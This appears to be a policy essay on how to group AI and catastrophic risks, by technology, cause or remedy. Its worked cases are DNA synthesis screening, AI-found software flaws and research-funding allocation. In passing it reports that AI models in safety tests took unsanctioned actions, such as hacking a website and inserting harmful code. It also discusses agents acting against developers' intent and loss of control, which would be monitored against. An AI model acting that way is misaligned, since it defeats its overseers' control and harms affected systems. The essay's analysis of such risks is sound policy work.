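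Competitive dynamics, the subdomain for E, contained only 1% of the risks in the 2024 version, although it appeared in 21% of the documents. Anyone judging importance by the number of entries would overlook it, even though competition can worsen several of the other risks.

A single person coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way. This would be worth testing before any regulator attached duties to a subdomain.

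### Three categories for governments

The International AI Safety Report has a narrower scope. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, it covers general-purpose systems, and in particular "emerging" risks from the most capable ones. D falls outside that scope if the grid runs on a small program that does nothing else.

IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists eight risks in three categories. Malicious use covers criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and a possible loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. These categories resemble misuse, accidents and structure, but systemic risks are broad harms that follow when very many people use AI, while structural risks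 come from incentives that lead people to cause harm. E concerns incentives, so it has no obvious place among the eight risks. F has none either, unless bias counts as a kind of unreliability.

The malfunction category includes both disobedient agents and systems that make mistakes. Some remedies, such as monitoring and an off switch, would help with both. But developers can often reduce mistakes by making a model more capable, which could make a disobedient agent more dangerous. An official with a single budget for malfunctions could fund reliability work that doesn't reduce the risk of losing control, or that increases it.

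That may not matter much for the report's own purpose, which is to summarise the science. It makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2026*. Three categories are easy to remember and help readers quickly find the evidence they want, but they become a problem if a government uses them to divide up responsibilities.

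### Causes and harms on one list

Galdon Clavell and colleagues object that most taxonomies mix up harms, mechanisms (the ways a harm surfaces) and root causes. Their example is a list with separate entries for "discriminatory outcomes", "dataset bias" and "lack of team diversity", which they class as a harm, a mechanism and a root cause respectively. An auditor has to know what to measure, where to look and what to recommend, and a flat list doesn't show which entries help with each task.

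The mixture also makes it hard to compare categories. Suppose a company with an all-male development team trains a hiring model on biased records, and the model rejects women. This single problem fits under three entries on the list. A funder supporting work on each entry might pay three groups to study parts of the same causal chain without asking them to talk to one another.

They find this fault in the MIT Repository but accept it as a consequence of keeping the entries from so many sources. The Repository's own domain taxonomy has it too, since it lists "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", which are causes of harm, alongside "environmental harm" as if all three were alternatives. If a company in a poorly regulated country skipped its environmental checks to keep up with a rival, the case would fit all three.

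Eticas names a harm in each subcategory and lists the mechanisms in a separate field. F belongs in a subcategory for systematically worse outcomes among protected groups, such as women or disabled people. Its field lists four mechanisms: disadvantage that builds up for people in several such groups, designs that exclude disabled people, poorer service for some groups, and unequal access to jobs, credit and other opportunities. An auditor of the hiring model would start with the last one.

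Their main worked example, leaks of personal data, shows why the mechanisms matter. A model can reveal an email address that somebody put into the current conversation, or one that it memorised in training. In the published test results they used for GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023, the model never revealed an address from the conversation when it had no example to copy. It revealed addresses 51% of the time after one example of a model doing so, and 84% after three. They give leaks from the conversation the worst severity score at rates of 60% or more, but give leaks of memorised data that score at 30% or more, because users cannot know that the model holds the data. The remedies also differ. A company using the model can keep private data out of conversations, but only the developer can keep it out of the training data.

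Eticas's auditors split a risk into separate subcategories if assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two risks if they would always test them together. This comes closer to grouping by remedy than most schemes do, because the boundaries depend on what somebody can do about a risk. But the auditors don't seem to apply the rule strictly. Leaks from conversations and leaks from memory remain a single subcategory, although they need different probes, data and thresholds. Testing is also only part of a remedy, and problems found by the same test may need different fixes. For example, two hiring models might fail the same audit, one because of its training data and the other because an employer set the wrong target.

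The line between mechanisms and causes is also unstable. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call dataset bias a mechanism and unrepresentative training data a cause, but many engineers would use the two phrases for the same thing. As Craver described, where a mechanism begins depends partly on who is looking.

Their ten main categories still mix different principles. Bias and Fairness is a harm. Governance covers weak accountability and poor documentation, which are causes. They write that systems often discriminate because no process required anyone to check for fairness before deployment, so F could go under either Bias and Fairness or Governance. Agentic AI groups risks by the type of system involved. The separate field makes the lower levels of the taxonomy more consistent, but helps less at the top level.

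Outsiders can check only part of this, because Eticas sells audits and keeps much of its method private. It has published 32 of its 70 subcategories, and has published lists of mechanisms only for its worked examples.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues also found that the 18 frameworks organise risks in four ways: by what can go wrong, by stage of a system's life, by the source of the risk, and by ethical principle. A Chinese government framework from September 2025, for example, separates risks that originate in the technology from those that arise in its use. None of the four ways groups risks by remedy. The researchers conclude that different users need different taxonomies, and that translating between them is more useful than agreeing on one.

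### Catalogues of remedies

Other researchers have started with remedies. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents that governments, standards bodies and researchers published between 2023 and 2025. They first tried five ways of clustering the measures from four of the documents: by stage of risk management, by stage of an AI system's life, by who carries out the measure, by the risk it addresses, and by whether it acts on the model or on people.

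They chose to group measures by the stage of the system's life and by whether the target was technical or human, because this scheme fit the largest share of measures. They then classified all the measures, revised the scheme to include those that had not fit, and tested it on a new document, repeating this process three times. The final version has four categories and 23 subcategories.

| Category | Measures | Share | Examples |
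|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk committees, protection for whistleblowers |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Alignment training, protecting models from theft |
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Audits, checks on users' identities, emergency shutdown |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Incident reports, access for outside researchers |

Sixteen measures did not fit any category. Some, such as "safety culture", described the state of an organisation more than a specific action it could take.

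The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025, first version) is a taxonomy of remedies, but it does not group risks by remedy. It groups measures by the kind of work they involve, whatever risks they reduce. The researchers wanted each cluster to contain measures that similar organisations would carry out, at a similar stage or through similar processes. This helps a manager who has to assign the work. It is less helpful to someone who is worried about a particular risk and wants to know what to do first, because the relevant measures are spread across categories. For example, checks on users' identities are under operational process, protection against theft is under technical and security, and a rule for halting deployment is under governance.

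The counts mostly show what the 13 documents discussed. Testing and auditing had 127 measures, while alignment training and similar methods had only nine. Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the counts as a measure of importance. One broad alignment method could do more about C than dozens of auditing procedures, and auditing is easier to split into separate procedures than alignment is.

Most of the documents were about organisations that build or deploy the most capable general-purpose models, which leaves out many people who could help. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* gives examples for all 23 subcategories, but none mentions DNA orders or disease surveillance. So two of the four remedies for A in the earlier illustrative table would be missing, the same two that also reduce B.

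### What organisations did after incidents

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, thought a taxonomy of remedies should also reflect what people do when something goes wrong. They gathered 9,705 news articles from three databases of AI incidents, including one the OECD maintains. They used the language model GPT-5-mini to identify the measures each article reported, and it found measures in 6,893 articles (71%).

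From an article about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app, for example, the model extracted nine. They included YouTube removing more than 50 channels, stopping advertisements on over 3.5 million videos, starting to use machine learning to find the worst content, and apologising.

The same model then drafted taxonomies from batches of 2,000 incidents. The researchers compared the drafts with the MIT taxonomy by hand and grouped whatever didn't match. This gave them four new categories:

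| New category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | Removing a feature, withdrawing a system, pausing its use in one country |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Lawsuits, prosecutions, fines, new rules |
| Financial, economic and market controls | Compensation, sanctions, bans on buying from a company |
| Avoidance and denial | Refusing responsibility, or insisting that the company had followed the rules |

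They also added incident investigation and a subcategory for training and support, which went into existing categories. With these, the taxonomy has 32 subcategories.

GPT-5-mini assigned 23,994 labels to the measures, up to five for each article, and 9,629 of them belonged to the new subcategories. Popchanovska and colleagues describe this as a 67% expansion, dividing the new labels by the 14,365 old ones. The new subcategories account for 40% of all labels. That is still a lot to be missing from the 13 documents, and it suggests that official lists include too little about courts, regulators and customers.

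Denial does not meet the usual definition of a remedy, so it does not belong on the list. Denying responsibility may limit what a company has to pay, but it doesn't make the harm less likely or less severe. Knowing how often companies respond this way is useful, but counting denials as remedies would credit companies for doing nothing about the harm.

The method also favours measures taken after harm occurs, and all four new categories mainly consist of these. If a developer's safeguards stop somebody from making a pathogen, newspapers have no incident to report, so the safeguards never enter the data. The categories would therefore be a poor guide to A, where the main aim is to prevent the first case. They would be more useful for F, where employers can correct a biased model and compensate the applicants it rejected.

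The labels may contain errors. The researchers checked 300 randomly chosen articles by hand, and found that rewording the model's instructions changed each category's share by only 1 to 3 percentage points, but a model can make the same mistake consistently. Saeri and colleagues had also tried using language models to extract measures, but gave up because the models sometimes omitted measures, merged them or made them up. Newer models may do better, but this study's checks focused more on the labels than on whether the model had found everything in the articles.

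*When AI Fails, What Works?* contains no evidence on which measures worked, because the researchers recorded what organisations did but didn't check whether the harm recurred. They also sorted the measures by type without tabulating them against types of risk, so a reader can't look up how organisations usually respond to discrimination or fraud.

### Matching remedies to risks

A table of that kind would let researchers group risks by remedy across the whole field, and parts of one already exist. Of the 13 documents that Saeri and colleagues used, seven explicitly link their measures to risks, two do so in passing and four don't. The seven contain 539 of the 831 measures. One of them, the Unified Control Framework, links the risk of AI pursuing its own goals (C) to a check on whether a system is aligned. Another, by Gipiškis and colleagues, pairs sources of risk with measures against them.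 The seven also include the expert ratings by Uuk and colleagues.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a survey by Wang and colleagues that matches the risks of language models to remedies at four stages of a model's life. The Initiative has also sorted laws and policies around the world by the risks they address. Laws and policies are one important kind of remedy, but they can address a risk without reducing it much.

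Nobody seems to have combined these links between risks and measures into a single map. The documents use different names for the same risks and different levels of detail, so their links can't simply be merged. Many measures aren't linked to any stated risk. Saeri and colleagues call a full mapping "a critical next step", because without one it is harder to choose a measure or tell whether it has worked.

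Matching the Repository's 24 subdomains of risk with the 23 subcategories of remedies would take 552 judgements, which a panel of experts could make. But categories as broad as "testing and auditing" would make different risks look alike. Matching each of the 831 measures with each of the 1,725 risks would avoid this problem, but it would take more than 1.4 million judgements, many of them about duplicates. Matching the individual measures with the 24 subdomains would take about 20,000, which is a lot but feasible, and the panel could begin with the measures that several documents recommend.

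The Repository contains only risks from AI, so even a complete map of this kind would have no row for B and would therefore understate the value of checks on DNA orders.

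## Two worked cases: engineered pathogens and software vulnerabilities

Checks on DNA orders predate concern about AI. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the order, as Mehta and Hopkins (2026) recount in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Scientists had also rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus from synthetic DNA. A US advisory board recommended in 2006 that officials focus on the point when a customer orders DNA, and the health department published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010. Screening usually means comparing the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checking who the customer is. Officials designed it for pathogens made without AI (case B), and many people now propose it for pathogens made with AI (case A).

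### Who would deal with pathogens

If a government grouped risks by technology, an AI office would be responsible for A. Its staff would press developers to vet some users, watch for suspicious conversations and train models to refuse dangerous questions. Nobody there would be responsible for B, or have much reason to ask what happens after the person in A closes the chat window.

Grouping by cause would give both cases to the police and security services, who look for people who intend harm. They might miss a careless researcher who orders something dangerous by mistake.

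Under grouping by remedy, a biosecurity office could be responsible for DNA screening, disease surveillance and vaccines. It would deal with A, B, the careless researcher and natural outbreaks together. But it wouldn't normally see an AI developer's logs, so it could miss a warning weeks before anybody ordered DNA.

A risk labelled as an AI risk can have a remedy that does not depend on whether AI was used. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) describes a British plan to regulate the use of AI in gene synthesis. One option is a law requiring laboratories that make DNA to check that customers are legitimate and to report worrying orders. Such a law would work just as well against someone who had never used AI. If legislators limited it to AI-designed sequences, suppliers would have to find out how each customer had designed an order, and the law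 would miss anyone who had designed a dangerous sequence without AI.

AI companies have also supported a remedy that they cannot carry out by refusing questions or retraining a model. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening of DNA orders in the United States, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter.

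### How much AI helps

The case for treating A separately from B depends on how much AI adds. Christine Wormuth, head of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says AI now outperforms many virologists with doctorates on questions about technical laboratory skills. Such questions test what a model knows, but not whether a beginner can use that knowledge.

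Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. Both groups worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts using the internet on three of the four sets for which Zhang had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

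All of those problems could be solved at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, the largest public trial of its kind. About 5% of those with AI (four people) completed the main series of tasks, against about 7% of those with only the internet (five people). With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling the separate tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced people's success or more than doubled it.

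The two results are compatible if a model can supply knowledge but not hands-on skill. In that case, AI removes one obstacle for the person in A and leaves others in place. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so its result should not be used as an estimate of what AI adds now.

The laboratory trial gives some support for treating A and B as one problem for the 2025 models, but Zhang's results are evidence against doing so for work done on a computer. Because the evidence is mixed, a developer should keep its own safeguards. A government has less need to settle the question before it acts, because several of its remedies work whether or not A and B are one problem.

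### What each safeguard can stop

The table compares the main safeguards. "Yes" means that the safeguard can help, not that it is enough.

| Safeguard | A: made with AI | B: made without AI | Natural outbreak | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI models | Yes | No | No | People can download some models and remove the limits |
| Screening DNA orders | Yes | Yes | No | Some suppliers don't screen, and some routes need no such order |
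| Disease surveillance | Yes | Yes | Yes | It works only after people are infected |
| Vaccines and prepared hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes | They take time and money to get ready |

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, partly because there are other ways to modify DNA. She wants more money for vaccine research and hospital readiness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or man-made.

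Britain has been spending on some of this. Its hospitals are starting to use rapid genetic tests that can identify an unfamiliar pathogen in the first patients, without the doctor needing to know where it came from. King's College London's *Britain's biological security strategy* says the tests are spreading from a handful of hospital trusts towards thirty.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) organises a whole national strategy roughly this way. It groups safeguards on AI models with DNA screening under prevention, then covers detection, attribution (working out who was responsible), response and resilience. This structure is close to the three defence layers described earlier, and it includes AI-specific measures alongside general ones without a separate list of AI risks.

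### The rules on DNA orders

In the United States, screening was voluntary for most of its history. A 2024 framework directed federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that followed it, but relied mainly on the suppliers to attest to their own compliance, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. The White House replaced the framework on 5 November 2026.

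NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the new policy requires anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

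These are real penalties, but they apply only to people who take federal research money. The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies and individuals, and the person in A or B may well be one of them. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, though they don't have to. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier.

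Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the US accounts for about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. They think such a US law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers.

The United Kingdom still relies on guidance. The *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2024, covers accidental as well as deliberate misuse. It asks suppliers to verify the customer's identity for every order and to have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. By August 2026 ministers were considering a legal requirement. The Star also reports that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had disbanded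 DSIT, so another part of government would presumably have to take over the guidance.

The European Union's rules would be the broadest of the three. The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would require every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU to screen. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. The act is not yet law, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

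China and India have large nucleic acid synthesis markets but no national screening policy, although BGI and some other big Chinese suppliers say they follow an industry standard. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that an international technical standard has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it.

Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, has tried to define success in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that a criminal can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through, because suppliers that don't screen could otherwise undo much of the benefit.

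Screening will have to become better as well as more widespread. The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system* warns that comparing orders with known pathogens becomes less reliable when AI can design sequences unlike anything in nature. AI can therefore weaken a remedy that A and B share, and better screening software would help restore it for both.

### Software vulnerabilities

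A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do things its makers didn't mean to allow, such as read another person's files. When somebody reports one, the program's maintainers have to confirm it, then write, test and release a fix. Users then have to install the fix, and until they do, an attacker can still use the flaw.

AI has made finding software vulnerabilities much faster. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, and that share has barely changed.

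The low percentage is some comfort, since most newly recorded flaws don't lead to attacks. But if the number of flaws doubles and the percentage stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also about doubles. The figure also excludes attacks that nobody has noticed.

Fixing flaws has been slower than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the total. Some reports may have been too recent to act on, and some fixes may be missing from the ledger, but the gap is large.

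A company with enough engineers can respond to a flood of reports by fixing many flaws quickly. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). A volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings can't respond in the same way, even if large companies depend on that program.

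Each grouping would put different people in charge:

| Grouping | Who would own the problem | What they would do | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| By technology | AI developers and an AI regulator | Restrict models that are good at finding flaws | Flaws that people find, and known flaws that nobody has fixed |
| By cause | Police for criminals, AI safety researchers for disobedient agents | Catch the criminals and retrain the agents | That criminals and agents can use the same flaw |
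| By remedy | Software makers and a national cybersecurity agency | Pay for fixes, get users to install them and limit what each account can reach | Why the attacker or agent wanted to get in, and what it might try next |

Suppose that AI tools find 300 flaws a month in a set of programs and the maintainers can fix 100. The backlog grows by 200 a month. If a regulator restricted the tools and halved discoveries, the backlog would still grow by 50 a month, and the undiscovered flaws would remain for someone else to find. If the maintainers could fix 300 a month, the backlog would stop growing.

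Once users install a fix, it also stops anyone from exploiting the flaw, whether that is a criminal with or without an AI model, a foreign intelligence service or an AI agent acting alone. The fix counts as a shared remedy under the strict rule because the maintainer has to write it only once.

Disobedient agents (case C) belong in this list because they may break into computers much as criminals do. The Star reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found models from OpenAI and Anthropic taking "unsanctioned" actions in safety tests, including hacking a website and trying to insert harmful code into software. A website with no usable flaw would have been harder to hack, whatever the model's reason. Secure systems therefore limit the damage from misalignment even when researchers can't explain or correct it.

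They offer less protection when somebody has already given away access. An agent with a company's passwords can delete the company's records without exploiting a vulnerability, so limits on its access still matter. Those limits don't prevent the harm an agent can do within its permitted job, so developers also need to monitor and train their agents.

### What remains specific to AI

AI developers' own measures are still needed alongside general defences. For example, developers can control access to their most capable models differently in the two cases. They can ask biologists to show where they work before a model answers their sensitive questions. In cybersecurity, they can give software maintainers access to a strong model before the public, so that defenders have a head start.

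Monitoring probably helps a developer detect misuse more with pathogens than with software, because few people have a good reason to ask for help making a deadly virus. But a maintainer and a criminal may both ask a model to look for flaws in the same program, and their questions could be identical, so the developer may have to judge by who the user is and what they do next.

A developer's records could also help investigators after an attack. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* makes a similar argument for keeping records of DNA orders: "awareness of traceability itself deters misuse". In A, investigators might have both the supplier's records and the developer's logs, while in B there would be no logs.

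The cases also differ in liability. A court could make a developer pay for harm that its model helped cause, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues devote an appendix to liability for the biological risks of AI models. The court would have to decide whether the model made a real difference, and the evidence on how much AI helps is unsettled. In B there is no AI developer to sue. In a software attack, the court may have to consider both the company that made the model and the company that left the flaw open. If only the model's developer had to pay, the software company would have less reason to fix its software.

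AI can also speed up attacks, though not equally in the two cases. Wormuth says AI can share lessons that would once have taken researchers years to learn in a laboratory, but the person in the pathogen case still has to wait for deliveries and for things to grow. Software attacks involve far less waiting. Many copies of an agent can search for flaws at once and try to exploit them soon after finding them, which leaves maintainers little time to respond. An AI developer that can quickly suspend a dangerous account or agent has a remedy that no software maker can provide.

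### Too late or too expensive

One objection to relying on general defences is that they take too long. The White House issued its screening policy 15 months after the deadline set by executive order, and the policy won't be fully in force until October 2027. The EU's rules may take longer. Disease surveillance can't detect a pathogen until it has infected someone, and a new vaccine comes later still. An AI developer can change which questions its model refuses without waiting for a legislature.

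They also cost money that governments have not always provided. 王 reports that NIST must set up the American screening system quickly without adequate funding, and that the biologist Kevin Esvelt expects a lot of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers. Suppliers that pay for screening compete with suppliers that don't. A country might spend heavily on surveillance for years before it caught an engineered pathogen.

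The point about timing is a good argument for having AI safeguards now, but a weaker one for relying on them alone. Model safeguards can fail or be bypassed by copying, and they never covered B. If they delay an attack by two years, a government can use that time to prepare screening and vaccines.

A fair cost comparison has to count every risk that a defence reduces. Suppose, using invented figures, that pathogens made with AI cause expected losses of £10 million a year, those made without AI another £10 million, and natural outbreaks £180 million. A safeguard on AI models that prevented 80% of the losses from pathogens made with AI would save £8 million a year. Surveillance that prevented 10% of all losses would save £20 million. An AI office that counted only the losses from pathogens made with AI would credit surveillance with £1 million and would probably reject it.

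The answer changes if AI makes attacks much more likely. If the expected losses from A rose to £100 million, the model safeguard would save £80 million and surveillance £29 million. If the two cost the same, the safeguard becomes the better purchase once the expected losses from A pass about £27 million. Better evidence on how much AI helps people carry out attacks would therefore be worth paying for, because it could change how a government divides its budget. But natural outbreaks alone would justify some of the spending on surveillance and vaccines.

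Some of the costs may also fall. *Closing the implementation gap* notes that the non-profit IBBIS already offers suppliers free software for screening sequences. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to strengthen biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threat it poses. In software, the models that find flaws can also draft fixes, although someone still has to check that each fix works and doesn't break anything else. Paying maintainers to do that checking would start to reduce the backlog well before legislators could agree on who may use which model.

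## Effects on research priorities

Suppose a foundation wants to spend its research budget on whatever is most likely to cause a catastrophe in the next ten years. Its advisers estimate a 2% chance of a catastrophe from a pathogen made with AI (case A), 2% from a pathogen made without AI (B) and 3% from an AI agent that knowingly acts against its developer's intent (C). These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that at most one of the three catastrophes can happen, so the foundation can add the percentages.

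| How the foundation groups them | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| By technology | AI (A and C), 5% | Biology without AI (B), 2% |
| By remedy | Pathogens (A and B), 4% | Disobedient agents (C), 3% |

AI comes first in one ranking and pathogens in the other, although the advisers haven't changed any of their estimates. If the foundation gave all its money to the top category, B would get nothing under the first grouping and C would get nothing under the second, even though C is the most likely of the three.

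A foundation that spent in proportion to risk would avoid this problem. A and B would each get two sevenths of the money and C would get three sevenths, no matter how the foundation grouped the cases. But the size of a risk is a poor guide to how much good the money would do.

### Ranking the measures

Suppose DNA screening would remove two of the four percentage points of risk from pathogens and cost 10 units of money, while a better way of monitoring agents would remove one of C's three points and cost 2.5 units. Monitoring would be better value because it would remove 0.4 points per unit, compared with 0.2 for screening, even though it deals with the smaller category and would remove less risk in total.

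That doesn't always mean the foundation should buy monitoring first. If it has 10 units and can pay for part of a screening system, it should spend 2.5 on monitoring and 7.5 on screening, which together remove 2.5 points. But if three quarters of a screening system is useless, the foundation should choose screening, which removes two points, over monitoring, which removes one. With 12.5 units it could buy both.

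This arithmetic doesn't use categories. A funder who knew what every measure cost, how much it reduced each risk and how the measures affected one another could work from a single list and ignore the categories. That funder would also have to count benefits outside its own field, such as the reduction in B when an AI programme pays for DNA screening.

Nobody has such a list, and one would be especially hard to write for research, because a project offers only a chance of finding a measure. If a project costs one unit and has a 10% chance of finding a way to remove two points of risk, it is worth 0.2 points per unit, before the cost of putting the measure into practice. If the chance is 20%, it is worth 0.4. The first figure equals the one for screening and the second equals the one for monitoring, and few reviewers could tell a 10% chance from a 20% one.

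Funders need categories, mostly to find candidate projects and people to judge them. A virologist will think of vaccines that a machine learning engineer would not. Reviewers can also estimate a project's chances better if they have seen similar projects succeed or fail.

Adam Finkel, a specialist in environmental risk, has proposed what he calls solution-focused risk assessment. Analysts start with several possible solutions and ask what each would achieve, instead of first measuring how dangerous a hazard is and leaving the remedies to someone else. By contrast, the staff who carried out the EPA's 1987 exercise deliberately ignored how controllable each problem was.

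Like grouping by remedy, the approach could overlook a risk such as C if nobody knows a good solution to it. Whoever writes the list of solutions also has a lot of power over the result. For example, a company could list three cheap measures and leave out the expensive one that works.

### Catastrophes with more than one cause

The foundation's percentages added up because each catastrophe had a single cause. The online essay *Existential Risk is a single category* gives an example with more than one: a nuclear war causes a partial collapse of civilisation, and an extremist group then ends the world with an engineered virus. According to the essay, there is no sensible answer to whether this is a nuclear or a biological risk, and the answer wouldn't matter. Existential risk is the chance of a certain kind of outcome, whatever its cause. It is more useful to ask how much each factor contributes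 to the total risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of such a war and, if it happens, a 10% chance that a group then releases the virus. Suppose also that people would survive either event alone. The chance of extinction by this route is then 1%, and either preventing the war or stopping the virus would remove all of it. A report that ranked research programmes by the risk each could remove would credit them with a total of two percentage points, although the whole risk is only one.

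The programmes also affect each other's value. Halving the chance of war cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%. If another funder then halves the chance of the virus, the risk falls to 0.25%, so the second halving removes half as much risk as the first. Neither funder can work out what its grant achieves without knowing what the other has done.

One reader objected that the essay's original question, which asked how much a climate policy would "mitigate" existential risk, assumed that the policy could only help. A policy that lowered emissions but slowed economic growth might leave societies less able to cope with other dangers. The author agreed about the wording but thought the example supported the essay's argument, because someone who looked only at "risk from climate change" could correctly find that the policy reduced it and miss an increase in total existential risk.

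The reader also thought that direct effects are much easier to reason about, and that nobody can look more than 50 years ahead without ignoring some effects. That is surely right, but it isn't a reason to stop at a category boundary. An analyst who follows a policy's effects through two or three steps will still miss some, but may find a large one in a category that someone else studies.

Competition between AI companies (case E) is often a joint cause of this kind. Suppose a company releases a disobedient agent early because a rival is close behind, and the harm that follows would not have happened without both the fault in the agent and the early release. Better alignment training might have prevented it, and so might a rule that slowed every company down. A funder can support research on both remedies, but shouldn't count the same prevented harm twice when adding up the benefits.

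### Spreading money evenly

People who can't tell which option deserves more money often give each option something, so the allocation depends on how someone has divided the options. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

In an experiment by Fox and colleagues, graduate students said how a university should divide financial aid among families in different income brackets. Their answers changed depending on where the experimenters drew the brackets. For example, someone who split the money equally among five brackets would give 60% of it to families earning under £50,000 if three of the brackets covered those families, but 20% if only one did.

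In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment at a liberal arts college where people had recently been arguing about financial aid. This was a hard test because stronger opinions can weaken partition dependence, but the effect still appeared clearly. In a second experiment, participants saw both sets of brackets and randomly assigned themselves to one, so they could see that the divisions were arbitrary. Their allocations still depended on the brackets they got.

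Not every experiment of this kind has been replicated. Fox, Ratner and Lieb reported in 2005 that people's choices of sweets depended on how the experimenters had divided the varieties among bowls. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, tried this task in three experiments with 300 participants in total. They found no clear effect in children and none in adults, even when they followed the original method closely. They dispute only that this task reliably produces partition dependence, not that the effect exists.

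The financial aid experiments are the better guide for a research funder. Participants divided a budget among named categories, as a funder does, while the sweets were grouped only by where they lay. But the participants were giving opinions about somebody else's money, without the expert reviews and past results that a foundation would have. The experiments show that people can be swayed by categories they know to be arbitrary, but they don't show how strongly this affects professional funders.

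If the foundation did divide its money evenly, first between its categories and then between the cases inside each one, the budget would look like this:

| Grouping | A: pathogen made with AI | B: pathogen made without AI | C: disobedient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| By technology | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| By remedy | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Three separate categories | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Switching from grouping by technology to grouping by remedy doubles the money for C and halves the money for B. Here grouping by technology is bad for C, the AI risk unrelated to biology, because C has to share half the money with A. An advocate for research on disobedient agents might therefore want "AI risk" to come first if the funder ranks categories, but prefer a separate category if the funder divides money evenly among them.

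Xing's second experiment suggests that warning the foundation's staff about the problem would not be enough. A better precaution would be to divide the budget twice, using different categories each time, and discuss every case where the two answers differ a lot. Morgan and colleagues give the same advice about rankings.

### A ranking by 272 experts

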